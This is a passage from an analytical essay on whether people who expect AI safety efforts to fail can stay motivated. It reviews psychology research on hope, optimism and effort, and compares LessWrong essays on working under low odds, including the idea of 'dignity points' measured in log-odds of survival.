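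The product looks like an expected value, so a large enough stake ought to make up for poor odds. Some research supports this. According to Bury, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues argue that wanting something badly can make people ready to act even when they expect little, but that high expectations don't make people ready to act when they hardly want the outcome. However, expectancy and value in these models are a person's working estimates, which may be far from the numbers she would write down, and this is a difficulty for premise 3.

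In 2013 the neuroscientists Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed a more exact account, the *expected value of control* model. Cognitive control is the mental effort of overriding habit to do what a task requires, such as checking a proof instead of a phone. As *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, the model treats this effort as a decision about reward. For each kind and amount of control it could apply, the brain estimates

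EVC(control) = Σ P(outcome | control) × V(outcome) − cost(control)

and applies the control with the highest result. The sum has the same form as the expected value of an action. The last term is there because mental effort is costly in itself, so a task has to promise enough to be worth the strain. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* describes the same weighing of outcomes against exertion, and notes that people tend to work faster when good performance earns a reward and more carefully when mistakes bring a penalty. Neuroscientists still disagree about the brain region at the centre of the model, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, describe its role as highly debated.

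For premise 3, the location matters less than the fact that nobody does this sum on paper. The researcher in the worked example believes her career is worth 800 expected lives, but that belief does not put the figure 800 into the estimate that governs whether she concentrates at work. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of saving lives grows with the square root of their number. Saving eight billion people would then feel about 90,000 times as good as saving one, and a one in ten million chance of doing so would feel worth less than a hundredth of saving one person for certain. She could accept every step of the written calculation and still feel almost no motivation from it.

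Her sense of the odds could also err in the other direction. Bury cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's well-known finding that people give small probabilities too much weight when making risky choices. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that this effect is stronger when the outcome stirs emotion, and suggested that hope might be one reason. But people also sometimes treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as zero, as in the insurance experiment that Wilkinson cites. A 2% chance of survival could therefore feel like much more than 2%, or like no chance at all.

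### Large problems and small contributions

People seem to lose their feel for large numbers. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, review experiments in which people cared more about the proportion of a problem solved than about the number of people helped. In one, participants were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives when the refugee camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. In another, a programme that saved two lives a year seemed better when four people were at risk than when 1,700 were. In a third, people gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98%, or even 85%, of 150 lives than to one described as saving 150 lives, with no percentage.

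If feelings follow proportions, safety work is at a disadvantage, because the researcher's whole career supplies about one part in 136,000 of a single bit of improvement in the odds of survival. But she has some protection against this effect. Participants gave more weight to the number of lives when they compared two programmes side by side, and an expected-value calculation is a side-by-side comparison. Survival is also all or nothing, so if humanity survives, the proportion saved is 100%. However, the experiments varied how many people a programme would save, so they don't show how people respond to a tiny chance of saving everybody.

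Västfjäll and colleagues ran experiments on *pseudoinefficacy*, their name for the illusion that help is ineffective because it can't reach everyone. They gave 94 undergraduates in Gothenburg seven ten-kronor coins for filling in a survey, then a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some students read about one hungry child, while others read about two and learned that their money would go to only one of them. The average donation was 26.5 kronor when there was one child and 20.2 kronor when there were two, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. Uncertainty may explain some of the difference, because students who read about two children didn't know which one they would be helping.

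Later experiments removed the uncertainty by naming the child who would get help. They measured "warm glow", the good feeling people expect from giving. Among 543 Americans, warm glow averaged 55 out of 100 for helping one child, 51 when there was also a child they couldn't help, and 47 when there were six. The drop from 55 to 47 is about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, people who saw two children they could help and one they couldn't reported slightly more warm glow (60) than people who saw only the two (56), but that difference could be chance, and it reversed when the same people rated both cases.

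Two further experiments tested possible causes. In the first, with 148 students, showing six neutral shapes beside the child made no difference to warm glow. In the second, with another 104 students, six unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child lowered warm glow about as much as six children in need did. The dampening therefore seems to come from bad feeling in general, which carries over into how people feel about the good they can do.

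Someone who thinks about extinction all day has plenty of bad feelings that can dampen the good feeling she gets from her work, so she may find it less satisfying than its expected value warrants. It is less clear that she will work less. Only the Gothenburg experiment with the coins measured donations, and Västfjäll and colleagues call those donations hypothetical in their discussion. They also acknowledge that negative feelings can motivate people, for example to give money to relieve guilt.

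### Puzzles that nobody could solve

Bury tried to change people's sense of their odds directly and see whether they gave up sooner. In two experiments, with 92 and 213 first-year students, participants tried five practice puzzles and were falsely told they had got none, one or four right. They then faced up to 25 more puzzles, none of which had a correct answer among the options. After each one, the computer told them they were wrong and offered to let them leave. Bury also varied the stake. In the first experiment, a good score would supposedly earn either $5 or $20. In the second, some students read that a top score was a sign of high intelligence and a successful career, and others did not.

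Neither the odds nor the stake had a detectable effect on how many puzzles students attempted or how long they worked. This mildly supports premise 3, but the test was weak. Students who had scored zero still put their chance of success at 33% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, while those who had supposedly scored four out of five put theirs at only 56% and 50%. The experiments therefore compared poor odds with roughly even ones, and nobody's estimate was near 2%. The larger rewards also didn't make students want success more, so the experiments can't show whether a greater stake would compensate for worse odds.

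### Hope at low odds

Hope would be useful to a pessimist only if it can outlast optimism, and there is fairly good evidence that it can. For *Giving hope a sporting chance* (2016), Bury, Michael Wenzel and Lydia Woodyatt asked supporters of struggling football teams how likely a win was, and how hopeful and optimistic they felt. Optimism rose in a straight line with the perceived chance of winning. Among the most committed supporters, hope rose steeply as soon as a win seemed possible, then levelled off, and rose again when a win became likely. Voters in state elections showed the same pattern. But supporters can't do much about the score, so this evidence doesn't show whether hope makes people try harder.

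The same researchers, Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt, took up that question in *Against the odds* (2019) with two surveys about climate change. Bury's thesis contains an earlier version of the analysis, with detailed figures. For the first survey, they recruited 155 Australians through online advertisements. On average, participants put the chance that Australians' actions would help slow climate change at about 35%. They rated their hope at 4.6 on a seven-point scale and their optimism at 3.3. They then answered questions about their support for action, including whether they favoured a carbon price, would spend $10,000 on solar panels, or would halve their driving and electricity use.

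Hope correlated more strongly with support for action (0.54) than optimism did (0.36). After Bury controlled for how much people cared about the environment and how likely they thought success was, hope explained a further 6% of the variation in support, while optimism added nothing detectable.

The second survey, of 377 students and paid panel members, gave a weaker result. Bury excluded 53 people who denied climate change or any human responsibility for it. Among the rest, hope accounted for only a further 1% of the variation, a result of borderline statistical significance. For people who cared a great deal, believing that success was *possible* was associated with support for action, but mostly not through hope. Bury suggests that some of them may have felt a duty to act whether or not it would work. If so, they are closer to the people the redundancy argument describes than to people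 who need hope.

These surveys asked people what they would do, such as buy solar panels, but didn't require them to do it. The puzzle experiments are better in this respect, because students rated their hope and then worked on the puzzles or gave up. In the first, hope correlated at 0.21 with the number of puzzles attempted and 0.23 with time spent, while optimism was not reliably related to either. In the second, each extra point of hope on the seven-point scale was associated with about 39 more seconds of work, in sessions averaging ten minutes. But each extra point of optimism was associated with about 43 more seconds, and the evidence was stronger for hope only because its estimate was more precise. Neither hope nor optimism was related to the number of puzzles attempted. Many students seem to have stopped trying and clicked through to the end, perhaps because they thought their course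 credit depended on finishing.

There is a further problem with crediting hope for this persistence. In the first experiment, how much students wanted to succeed predicted the number of puzzles better than hope did, with a correlation of 0.35. Wanting and hoping also went together, at 0.42. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives the relationship between hope and persistence among people who want success equally:

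(0.21 − 0.42 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.35²)) ≈ 0.07

The same adjustment reduces the correlation between hope and time from 0.23 to about 0.11 in the first experiment, and from 0.18 to about 0.10 in the second, using Bury's measure of personal investment. The adjusted correlations are not reliably different from zero in samples of this size.

How damaging this is depends on what substantial hope is. If it is mostly strong desire, as Elizabeth Jackson thinks, the adjustment removes part of hope itself. If it is something in addition to desire, as the example of two novelists with equal desires was meant to suggest, the puzzles provide little evidence that it has any effect. The first climate survey is better evidence for this additional element, because hope still predicted support among people who were equally invested.

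Daydreaming about success may not help either. Bury cites research by Gabriele Oettingen and colleagues showing that idealised fantasies about the future reduce motivation. This challenges Martin's view that hopeful people strengthen their desire by fantasising, unless their fantasies include the obstacles.

### Why hopeful people might be more active

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which ranged from eating less meat to lobbying officials. "Hopium", a blend of "hope" and "opium", means hope that soothes people into doing nothing. Across the studies that measured hope, its average correlation with engagement was 0.18, so differences in hope accounted for about 3% of the differences in engagement. The correlation varied a great deal, and much of that variation depended on what people were hopeful about.

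| What people were hopeful about | Studies | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take | 7 | 0.40 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| A message they had just seen | 9 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Climate change being no great problem | 5 | −0.40 |

People who hope because they think there is no serious problem are less engaged. That kind of hope is closer to optimism, and someone who expects extinction does not have it. She could have the kind in the first row, which is based on what she and others can do. But this kind is hard to separate from *efficacy*, the belief that one's actions make a difference. In the worked example, someone with a strong sense of efficacy believes that Δ is large, and that belief raises the expected value of her work even without hope.

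These correlations cannot show that hope causes effort. Effort may instead cause hope, for example when people join a campaign and meet others who are working on the problem. A sense of efficacy may also produce both. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which the link between hope and climate engagement disappeared or reversed once the analysis controlled for efficacy. Statistical controls can only address alternative explanations that researchers have measured. All 22 of the purely correlational studies also measured hope and engagement at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first.

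### Experiments that tried to raise hope

Experiments can better show whether hopeful messages increase engagement, because researchers randomly assign who receives them. Geiger and colleagues found 33 attempts to raise hope across 24 studies. On average, these attempts increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations, which means a typical person who saw the hopeful material was more engaged than about 53% of people who didn't. The confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.17, so the true average could be practically zero.

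The average effect may be small because the interventions raised hope by only 0.31 of a standard deviation. If hope affects engagement as strongly as the correlation of 0.18 suggests, that rise should increase engagement by about 0.06, close to the observed 0.08. The small effect is therefore compatible with hope affecting engagement.

Comparing experiments is a better test of whether hope drives engagement. If it does, the interventions that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. That pattern appeared only when one extreme result was included. Without that result, the relationship was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Geiger and colleagues conclude that hope may be a side effect of whatever makes the better interventions work, such as an increased sense of efficacy.

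The kind of intervention also mattered. Messages that society could solve the problem, the most common kind, raised engagement by only 0.05 of a standard deviation across 12 tests, which could easily be chance. Messages about what the individual could contribute raised it by 0.18, but there were only two tests. Longer experiences, such as a training programme or a climate simulation, raised it by 0.49, but there were only two tests of these as well, and both compared participants with their own earlier answers instead of with a control group. People who sign up for a training programme may report feeling more engaged afterwards for reasons other than the programme's effect.

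Bury's defence of hope is that an upbeat message may make people think success is *likely*, and so push them out of the range in which hope matters most. A better test would stress that the outcome is important and still possible, without making the odds sound better. This is a reasonable objection to experiments that reassure people, and it means that the small average effect is weak evidence about hope when the odds are 2%. But it is more a proposal for an experiment than a finding.

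A much larger experiment suggests that short messages of any kind may do little to increase effort. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 interventions chosen from experts' suggestions. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports 59,508 eligible participants in 63 countries. The interventions had small effects on beliefs and support for policy. None made people do more of a tedious task that earned real trees for planting, and several made them do less. One of the 11 described successful collective action, which is close to a hopeful message about society. Another, designed to stir negative emotions, did the most to make people willing to share information about climate change. The experiment did not test hope as such, but it shows that changes in what people say can be a poor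 guide to changes in how much tedious work they do.

### Acting without expecting success

Protest movements seem likely to include people who act without much hope. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) surveyed 332 German students about tuition fees, 156 Muslim students in India about the disadvantages Muslims face there, and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy. They asked participants how much they thought their group, or citizens generally, could change things, how angry they were, and what actions they would take or support.

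People who believed ordinary campaigning could work were more willing to take part in it. For each extra point of belief that students could win, on a seven-point scale, the German students were about a third of a point more willing to demonstrate, sign petitions or write flyers. British Muslims with more faith in the political system were more willing to vote, and somewhat more willing to lobby or march. Low expectations were linked to more radical attitudes only for violence, and the link was weak. It appeared among the German students, and among British Muslims for attacks on military targets but not on civilians. In India the link was not statistically reliable.

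The surveys suggest that anger, and not only hope, can motivate people to campaign, though they do not show that people campaign just as hard when they expect to lose. Among the German students, anger at the fees predicted willingness to protest even after allowing for how likely they thought success was, and anger did the same among the British Muslims. People can be angry about a wrong however small the chance of putting it right. This modestly supports premise 3, since it means that hope is not the only thing that can keep people active. It does not support the idea that the expected-value judgement motivates them.

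Like the climate surveys, these studies measured attitudes and intentions only once, so protesting may have made people angrier or more confident, rather than anger or confidence leading them to protest. Tausch and colleagues also cite an experiment by Stephen Wright and others in which a lack of hope for improving their position best distinguished people who chose to break the rules from those who worked within them. If that holds outside the laboratory, losing hope may change what kind of action people take as well as how much.

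### What carries over to AI safety work

Climate change resembles AI safety in that the problem is enormous, each person's contribution is tiny, and success depends on many other people. But the average respondent in Bury's first climate survey put the chance of a useful effect at about one in three. Someone who puts survival at 2% sees much lower odds, and it is unclear whether the steep rise in hope just above zero would still matter after ten years at 2%.

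Most of the people in these studies had also not committed themselves to a cause. Of the 46 studies that Geiger and colleagues combined, only one sampled climate activists. A safety researcher has already chosen to act, which is what hopeful messages are meant to encourage, so their average effect on the public may not predict their effect on her. Interviewing people who now work in the field would bias the results in a different way, because it would miss those who became discouraged and left. A good study would follow people from the time they joined, including those who quit, and measure hope separately from desire, sense of efficacy and estimate of the odds.

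The largest gap is in how long the studies lasted. Premise 3 requires people to keep going for years, but the puzzle sessions lasted minutes and only three of the climate experiments checked engagement at a later date. Bury ran two further studies of hope over time, one with PhD candidates, and concludes that among people who cared about the outcome, those with more hope tended to keep up their effort. The PhD study is closer to a research career, but PhD candidates usually have far better odds than 2% and can know within a few years whether they have succeeded.

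A safety researcher can expect rewards besides the survival of humanity. This week's experiment may well work, her colleagues may find the result useful, and she will almost certainly be paid. If effort depends on the brain's own estimate of what effort will bring, these nearer rewards could sustain her even if the distant one hardly motivates her. She could then work without hoping for survival, as in the redundancy argument. The expected-value judgement might have led her to choose the career, but the nearer rewards would keep her working from day to day. However, a paper can be likely to succeed and still do nothing to improve the odds of survival, so she would have to redo the calculation from time to time to check that the work she finds rewarding is still the work she meant to do.

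## What people who expect failure use in place of hope

None of the studies of effort included people who work on AI safety while expecting it to fail. Several such people have described what keeps them going, and some say they have no hope. If an expected-value judgement alone motivated one of them, premise 3 would be true of at least that person. Her effort should then depend on its expected value, so she would ease off when her work could hardly change the odds and leave for another job if it promised to do more good.

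### A goal within reach

The best-known account is a post usually called "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky published it on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI write. He argued that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what its makers intend, and would not even put up much of a fight. He then conceded much of the case against premise 3, writing that at such odds doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%", and that people may find it hard to stay motivated.

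He proposed that readers set their hearts on helping humanity die with a little more dignity, instead of on survival, which they probably would not get. He thought it more dignified for humanity to die after somebody had understood the danger and warned the people in charge than to die without anyone having noticed. He measured dignity in bits of log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles humanity's odds earns one point, however low those odds were. He added, half joking, that anyone who earns humanity one point earns a hundred for themselves. Someone who does not expect humanity to survive can still hope to earn such points within a career.

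Because of the April 1 date, readers could not be sure how seriously to take this. At the end, an imagined questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then adds that it may be a preview of what he will need to say later. Speyer admits not knowing how far Yudkowsky endorses the idea. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish is more confident that Yudkowsky is serious, because he has heard him say nearly all of it on other days of the year.

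Yudkowsky's own effort did vary with his estimate of the odds. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and had burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. An expected-value reasoner would do the same, because effort changes the odds most when they are near even. But a discouraged person would also slow down, and Yudkowsky gave another reason as well: he had already earned a lot of dignity and could be kind to himself. His history is consistent with premise 3 but is only weak evidence for it.

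The post drew more than 500 comments, and people reacted in opposite ways. One commenter, whose reply many others admired, doubted they would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. Another said the post had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves, because they could no longer leave it to the experts.

A third commenter came close to doing the calculation. They had a well-paid job and gave to charity, but now thought the years of healthy life their donations bought were worth only about 40% of what they had seemed, because the people they helped would die in the same catastrophe. They reasoned that looking for a way to prevent it might be a better use of their time, unless the chance of success was exactly zero. This commenter did seem drawn towards a different career because of the figures, though they also mentioned the thought of family and friends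 dying. Like the other reactions, the comment records only how someone felt on reading the post, so we don't know whether the feeling lasted.

### Changing the goal instead of the belief

Cleo Nardo, another writer on LessWrong, describes three ways to avoid giving up when nothing you can do has a decent chance of working. You can change your psychology so that poor odds don't stop you, change your beliefs so that you no longer think the odds are poor, or change your goal, as Yudkowsky suggests.

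Nardo thinks changing your psychology would be best, but people have rarely managed it. Changing your beliefs is dangerous because each belief supports others. Someone who persuades herself that her project will probably save the world will make bad predictions about AI and bad decisions based on them. If she changes her goal from survival to raising the odds of survival, she can leave all her beliefs as they are. She can also make partial progress toward the new goal, whereas humanity either survives or doesn't. Nardo compares her to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath rather than talk themselves into expecting a miracle.

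Nardo calls the changed belief "hope", but it is really optimism. A person can want survival, keep it vividly in mind and draw energy from it without raising her estimate of the odds. The objection to false beliefs would not apply to that change in her psychology. So Nardo's argument gives good reason to avoid self-deception but little reason to avoid substantial hope.

Changing goals also has a drawback. Nardo acknowledges that the best way to pursue the new goal may not be the best way to pursue the old one. Whether dignity points are a safe substitute depends on how often the best ways to pursue the two goals differ.

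### When dignity points and survival disagree

If a researcher knows how likely survival is now and how much each project would change that likelihood, the project that adds the most bits to the log-odds of survival also adds the most probability, because log-odds rise whenever probability rises.

They can disagree if she is unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose she has a credence of 90% that the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a credence of 10% that it is 50%. Project A is research that would help only if the problem is as hard as she fears, and in that case it would add one bit. Project B is a set of ordinary precautions that would help only in the easier case, where it would add half a bit. One bit takes 0.1% to just under 0.2%. Half a bit multiplies the odds by the square root of two, which takes 50% to 58.6%. She can now average each project's effect over the two cases:

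Project A: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 bits, or 0.9 × 0.0998 = 0.09 percentage points

Project B: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 bits, or 0.1 × 8.58 = 0.86 percentage points

Project A earns 18 times as many dignity points as Project B, but B raises the chance of survival more than nine times as much. Counting only people now alive, A saves about 7 million expected lives and B about 69 million. Choosing by average dignity points therefore means picking A and giving up more than 60 million expected lives.

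The rankings disagree because she averages the bits. She can avoid this by first working out her overall credence in survival, about 5.1%, and then converting it into log-odds. Project A then adds about 0.03 bits and Project B about 0.24, so the rankings agree again. They always will, because she is now taking the log-odds of a single probability.

But this fix gives up an advantage of bits that a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, which is that people who disagree about the odds can still agree about progress. Suppose one person puts the risk of doom at 20% and another at 99%, and a research breakthrough cuts the first estimate to 10% and the second to 98%. The first person sees ten times as much progress as the second in percentage points, but both see roughly one bit. Another commenter compared them to survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that land lies to the west but not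 how far. They can agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west. If the researcher has to average over her guesses about how far away the shore is, the bits she counts will depend on those guesses, and people who guess differently will no longer agree about progress.

Averaging log-odds can make ignorance look better than knowledge. Suppose someone thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Her overall credence is 0.55%, or about −7.5 bits in log-odds. If she learns which is right, her score will be either −10.0 or −6.6, for an average of −8.3. Learning the answer would lower her score by 0.8 bits on average, although it wouldn't by itself change humanity's chances and might help her choose a better project. Taking the score literally would give her a reason to stay ignorant, which is not what Yudkowsky wanted. In the same post, he warned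 against acting as if an unlikely plan will work, because he thought survival depended on people who kept facing the facts.

In the discussion under the post, one defence of counting bits compares safety work to repeated betting. A gambler who expects to bet again tomorrow would be foolish to stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money, even though the bet has a positive expected value. She does better with gains that compound, and improvements in very low odds can compound too. Ten doublings of the odds would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to 50.6%. The first adds only a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds about 17, but all ten are needed. So in the short run it can make sense to collect bits, even for someone who ultimately cares only about the probability of survival.

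This is a good argument if enough other people will supply the remaining bits. Yudkowsky instead predicted that a handful of projects would contribute a few more bits and that everyone would then die. If "a few" means three, the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who expects a steady supply of improvements should already estimate higher odds. The argument therefore works better for people who are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

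Someone could use dignity points to keep up morale and to compare projects that would help in the same circumstances. But she should go back to the probabilities when choosing between preparing for a hard problem and an easier one.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but he objects to the attitude of "dying with dignity". He finds the phrase depressing because it makes him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He replaces it with the idea of "outs", from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she tries to limit the damage. Instead, she should work out which cards would still let her win if she drew them, which are her outs, and play so that she can use one if it comes.

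Ladish thinks his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's. A player who plays to her outs knows that she will probably lose but plays carefully until the game is over. For AI safety, he says, this may mean spending most of the time looking for outs, such as untested alignment strategies, talented researchers, or policies that would slow down an arms race.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Ladish recommends hope. He enjoys thinking about the future humanity could have, and says that focusing his emotions on it gets him up in the morning. This is substantial hope without optimism, because he gives the good outcome the same odds as the pessimists do but makes a habit of thinking about it and feeling drawn to it. Gabriele Oettingen's research on idealised fantasies suggests that such a habit can also sap motivation, so it may matter that he looks for ways to reach the future he imagines.

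Ruby Bloom, who also writes on LessWrong, reviewed many of these essays in 2025 in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*. Bloom does not object to Ladish's strategy but worries that the image of playing to one's outs could lead people towards unrealistic plans. A friend who plays *Magic* pointed out that it can mean relying on a 10% chance followed by an independent 30% chance, which gives a 3% chance of winning. That may be the right bet in a card game, where a player can count the cards, but nobody has a list of the outs in AI safety. A more modest aim, such as understanding better what goes on inside AI systems, could help in many unforeseen situations.

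Bloom also doubts that many people can put the odds very low and still feel motivated by the outcome. Bloom suggests they may have quietly adopted the goal of playing their outs as well as they can, which would be "dignity points by another name". This is possible, since a card player may enjoy playing a lost position well whether or not she still imagines winning. Ladish's report that a vision of the future gets him out of bed is some evidence that he hasn't changed goals in this way, but it is one person's self-report.

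Some writers defend a weaker form of hope. The short post *i have hope* responds to "Little Echo", a December 2025 essay in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote "I believe that we will win". The post defines hope as thinking that winning is possible and worth working to make more likely. This is little more than thin hope, which anyone who works because of premise 2 already has.

### Carol, who feels no hope and works anyway

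In *Fighting without hope*, Akash distinguishes three things that people often confuse. *Epistemic hope*, or optimism, is thinking that your plan is likely to work. *Emotional hope* is feeling good about the plan, whatever its chances. *Effort* is how much time and energy you put in. In Akash's example, Alice gives her plan an 80% chance of working, feels good about it and works hard. Bob gives his plan less than 10% but also works hard, because he is proud of taking on something so difficult. Carol also gives her plan less than 10% and feels frustrated and hopeless, but she works as hard as the others.

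Premise 3 requires someone like Carol, but it is not clear why she fights. Akash first answers that "she just does". He then suggests that she may think fighting is dignified, or that it makes sense when nobody knows enough to rule out success. Or she may fight out of habit, to impress her friends, or because she sees herself as someone who tries, has nothing better to do, or has something to protect. Of these reasons, only the one about uncertainty resembles an expected-value judgement. Wanting to protect something supplies the value in the calculation but not the probability.

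Carol is also invented. Akash says he sometimes feels like her, but feeling hopeless on some days is different from working for years without hope. He attributes his opening motto, "We've given up hope, but not the fight", to "Nate Soares, probably", but Soares told a podcast in 2026 that the Hugging Face incident gave him hope. Pessimists' hopes rise and fall like other people's, and someone who works through a hopeless month may be relying on the memory of a more hopeful one.

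Akash ends with ten things that have helped him when his hope was low, including expected-value reasoning. He reminds himself that people are bad at feeling the size of large numbers, and that a career with a small chance of reducing the risk may still be worth a great deal, provided it isn't equally likely to increase the risk. The other nine include spending time with people he admires, recovering the curiosity he felt when he first learned about the subject, and remembering Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. Sendler is an awkward model for a safety researcher because each child she got out was a success in itself, even though her cause was desperate.

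Readers of the post offered their own methods. One uses expected value to rank the available options, picks the best, and then hardly thinks about the chance of success unless major news arrives. While working, this person takes comfort only in doing the right thing. Poor odds can discourage people only while they are thinking about them, so this method limits the discouragement. Another reader, a healthcare worker in Uganda, said the problem hardly arose for someone who had the joys of treating patients, and expressed awe at people who could work towards distant goals with low odds.

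### Trying because there is a problem

*Solemn Courage*, an essay the LessWrong user aysja posted in February, is the clearest statement from 2026 by someone who says expected outcomes don't drive them. Aysja was writing a book related to AI risk and had been seriously ill with long covid. Sometimes the sentences seemed far too small to affect anything, and aysja doubted that anyone would listen. On better days the doubts receded, though the odds had not changed. Aysja writes that the outcomes matter, "but that isn’t where the motivation comes from", and is going to try to fix the problem because it is there.

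The essay's model is Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who sets out to destroy the Ring with no assurance that he will succeed or survive. aysja calls this attitude solemn courage, which means looking at a frightening situation without flinching and then trying anyway. Frodo still has some hope. aysja writes that he and Sam go on because "there is a chance to save the Shire", and ends the essay by wishing that more people would look at reality without losing hope. Trying still seems to make sense only if there is some chance of success, though the size of that chance appears to matter very little.

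This differs from expected-value reasoning, in which size always matters. Suppose aysja learned that the book had a tenth of the influence it had seemed to have, and that another project would do much more. An author reasoning by expected value would switch, but one who writes simply because there is a problem could keep writing, since the problem would still be there. This kind of courage can help people keep working after bad news about the odds, but it can also lead them to continue when they have good reasons to stop.

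Guilt has the same weakness. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez (2026) told Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org, that she found it hard to shake the idea that fear and guilt would make her work as much as she thought she should. Greenberg agreed that guilt often works, but he called it "dirty fuel", a term he credits to Stephen Zerfas, because people who rely on it suffer a lot psychologically and may burn out. When he asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, she said she would turn it down much closer to zero. Guilt can keep someone working without hope, but it grows with how far they think they are falling short, which has no fixed relation to how much good another hour of work would do.

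Rodriguez also has a gentler method. She lets herself feel sad about the possible worlds in which nothing could have helped, then acts as if she lives in one where her work can make a difference. Ignoring the other worlds doesn't change which safety project looks best, because worlds in which her work changes nothing add nothing to its expected value. She describes playing a part in the remaining worlds as "really meaningful", a feeling the calculation alone apparently didn't give her. Greenberg replied that anyone who isn't certain of doom has room for hope, even at low odds.

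He had also surveyed about 80 people who worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they considered important. Some said starting concrete work made them less anxious. That relief comes quickly and doesn't depend on whether humanity survives, so a person could keep going partly because stopping would feel worse.

### Small odds, a huge value and a good person

Bloom describes a personal approach in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). The guide compares the situation to a loved one's terminal illness, except that the illness is also one's own and everyone else's. Bloom had recently become a parent and could not promise that the child would reach adolescence. The guide rejects any comfort that distorts the truth, including "finding hope because 'there’s a chance'".

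Bloom then argues that even if the odds are small, the future is so valuable that the expected value is still enormous. If a fire burned $999,000 of your million dollars, you wouldn't burn the remaining $1,000. This comparison is a good reply to people who think losing hope makes everything pointless. It is less helpful for judging whether the effort is worthwhile, since keeping $1,000 takes no work, while a career in safety research takes decades of it. Bloom tentatively puts the chance that things still go well at 3% or 5%, which is high enough that the argument doesn't depend on an astronomically large future.

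Bloom also asks how a good person would live in such times, and answers that a good person would not retire to the countryside. Bloom expects to take satisfaction in having lived well. On this view, consequences ultimately decide what counts as virtuous, but the human mind condenses them into virtues better than into principles about consequences. A soldier who thinks "I don't abandon my friends" may act better under fire than one who tries to estimate the effects of staying. Premise 3 leaves out this step, in which the idea of a good person turns the reason Bloom gets from the calculation into something a person with limited reasoning ability can act on every day.

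The guide spends more space on painful feelings than on either reasons or virtues. Bloom recommends letting grief and fear exist without struggling to get rid of them, an approach borrowed from a family of psychological treatments that includes acceptance and commitment therapy. Bloom says that almost any emotion is tolerable and that fighting it makes it worse. Someone can accept the feeling without accepting the situation. She can feel miserable about the likely end of the world, still enjoy dinner with her family, and go back to work the next day.

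Bloom's method of living with bad feeling can remove an obstacle to the work, but it doesn't supply a motive for it. If bad feeling dulls the satisfaction people take in helping, as it appeared to in experiments on warm glow, the method could restore some of the motivation they already had. It would also make them less tempted to believe something more comfortable. Bloom's only evidence is personal experience, so the guide shows how one person copes rather than how most people could.

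In comments on the other essays, Bloom mentions another motive, avoiding regret. When Bloom's wife had cancer, which she survived, Bloom did many things to avoid realizing later that something else might have helped. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that it would have been much sadder to face the end wondering whether a serious effort might have solved alignment. This motive doesn't require optimism, but it usually depends on people being alive later to look back, and Bloom notes that extinction may prevent that. People can still anticipate regret now, or feel it in the last days if they have any warning.

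Like Yudkowsky, Bloom lets effort vary with the odds of success. When effort has little effect on the outcome, it makes less sense to sacrifice so much of the present and more sense to spend time on hobbies and with family. Expected-value reasoning supports this, so a pessimist who follows it faithfully can do less safety work than an equally committed colleague who thinks the odds are about even.

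### Carrying on as normal

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* comes closest to the pure form of the redundancy argument. "EU" stands for expected utility, which is expected value measured by what the person cares about. The post credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with its central thought, which is that even if humanity is probably doomed, the expected value of trying hard is still on the order of saving a whole planet's civilisation. It argues that gloomy feelings are useful only when they concern something you can affect, and that worrying about a fixed amount of doom is like worrying about money already spent. It therefore recommends letting yourself feel bad news and then maximising as before.

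The case for safety work doesn't require a claim as strong as the one about saving a planet. The researcher in the worked example adds one in ten million to the chance of survival over her career, so she would save eight billion lives in expectation only if there were 80 quadrillion future people. On Kosonen's assumptions about population, humanity would have to last about 580 million years to reach that number. The claim is plausible only for someone who expects space settlement or digital minds, or who thinks their own contribution is far larger than this researcher's.

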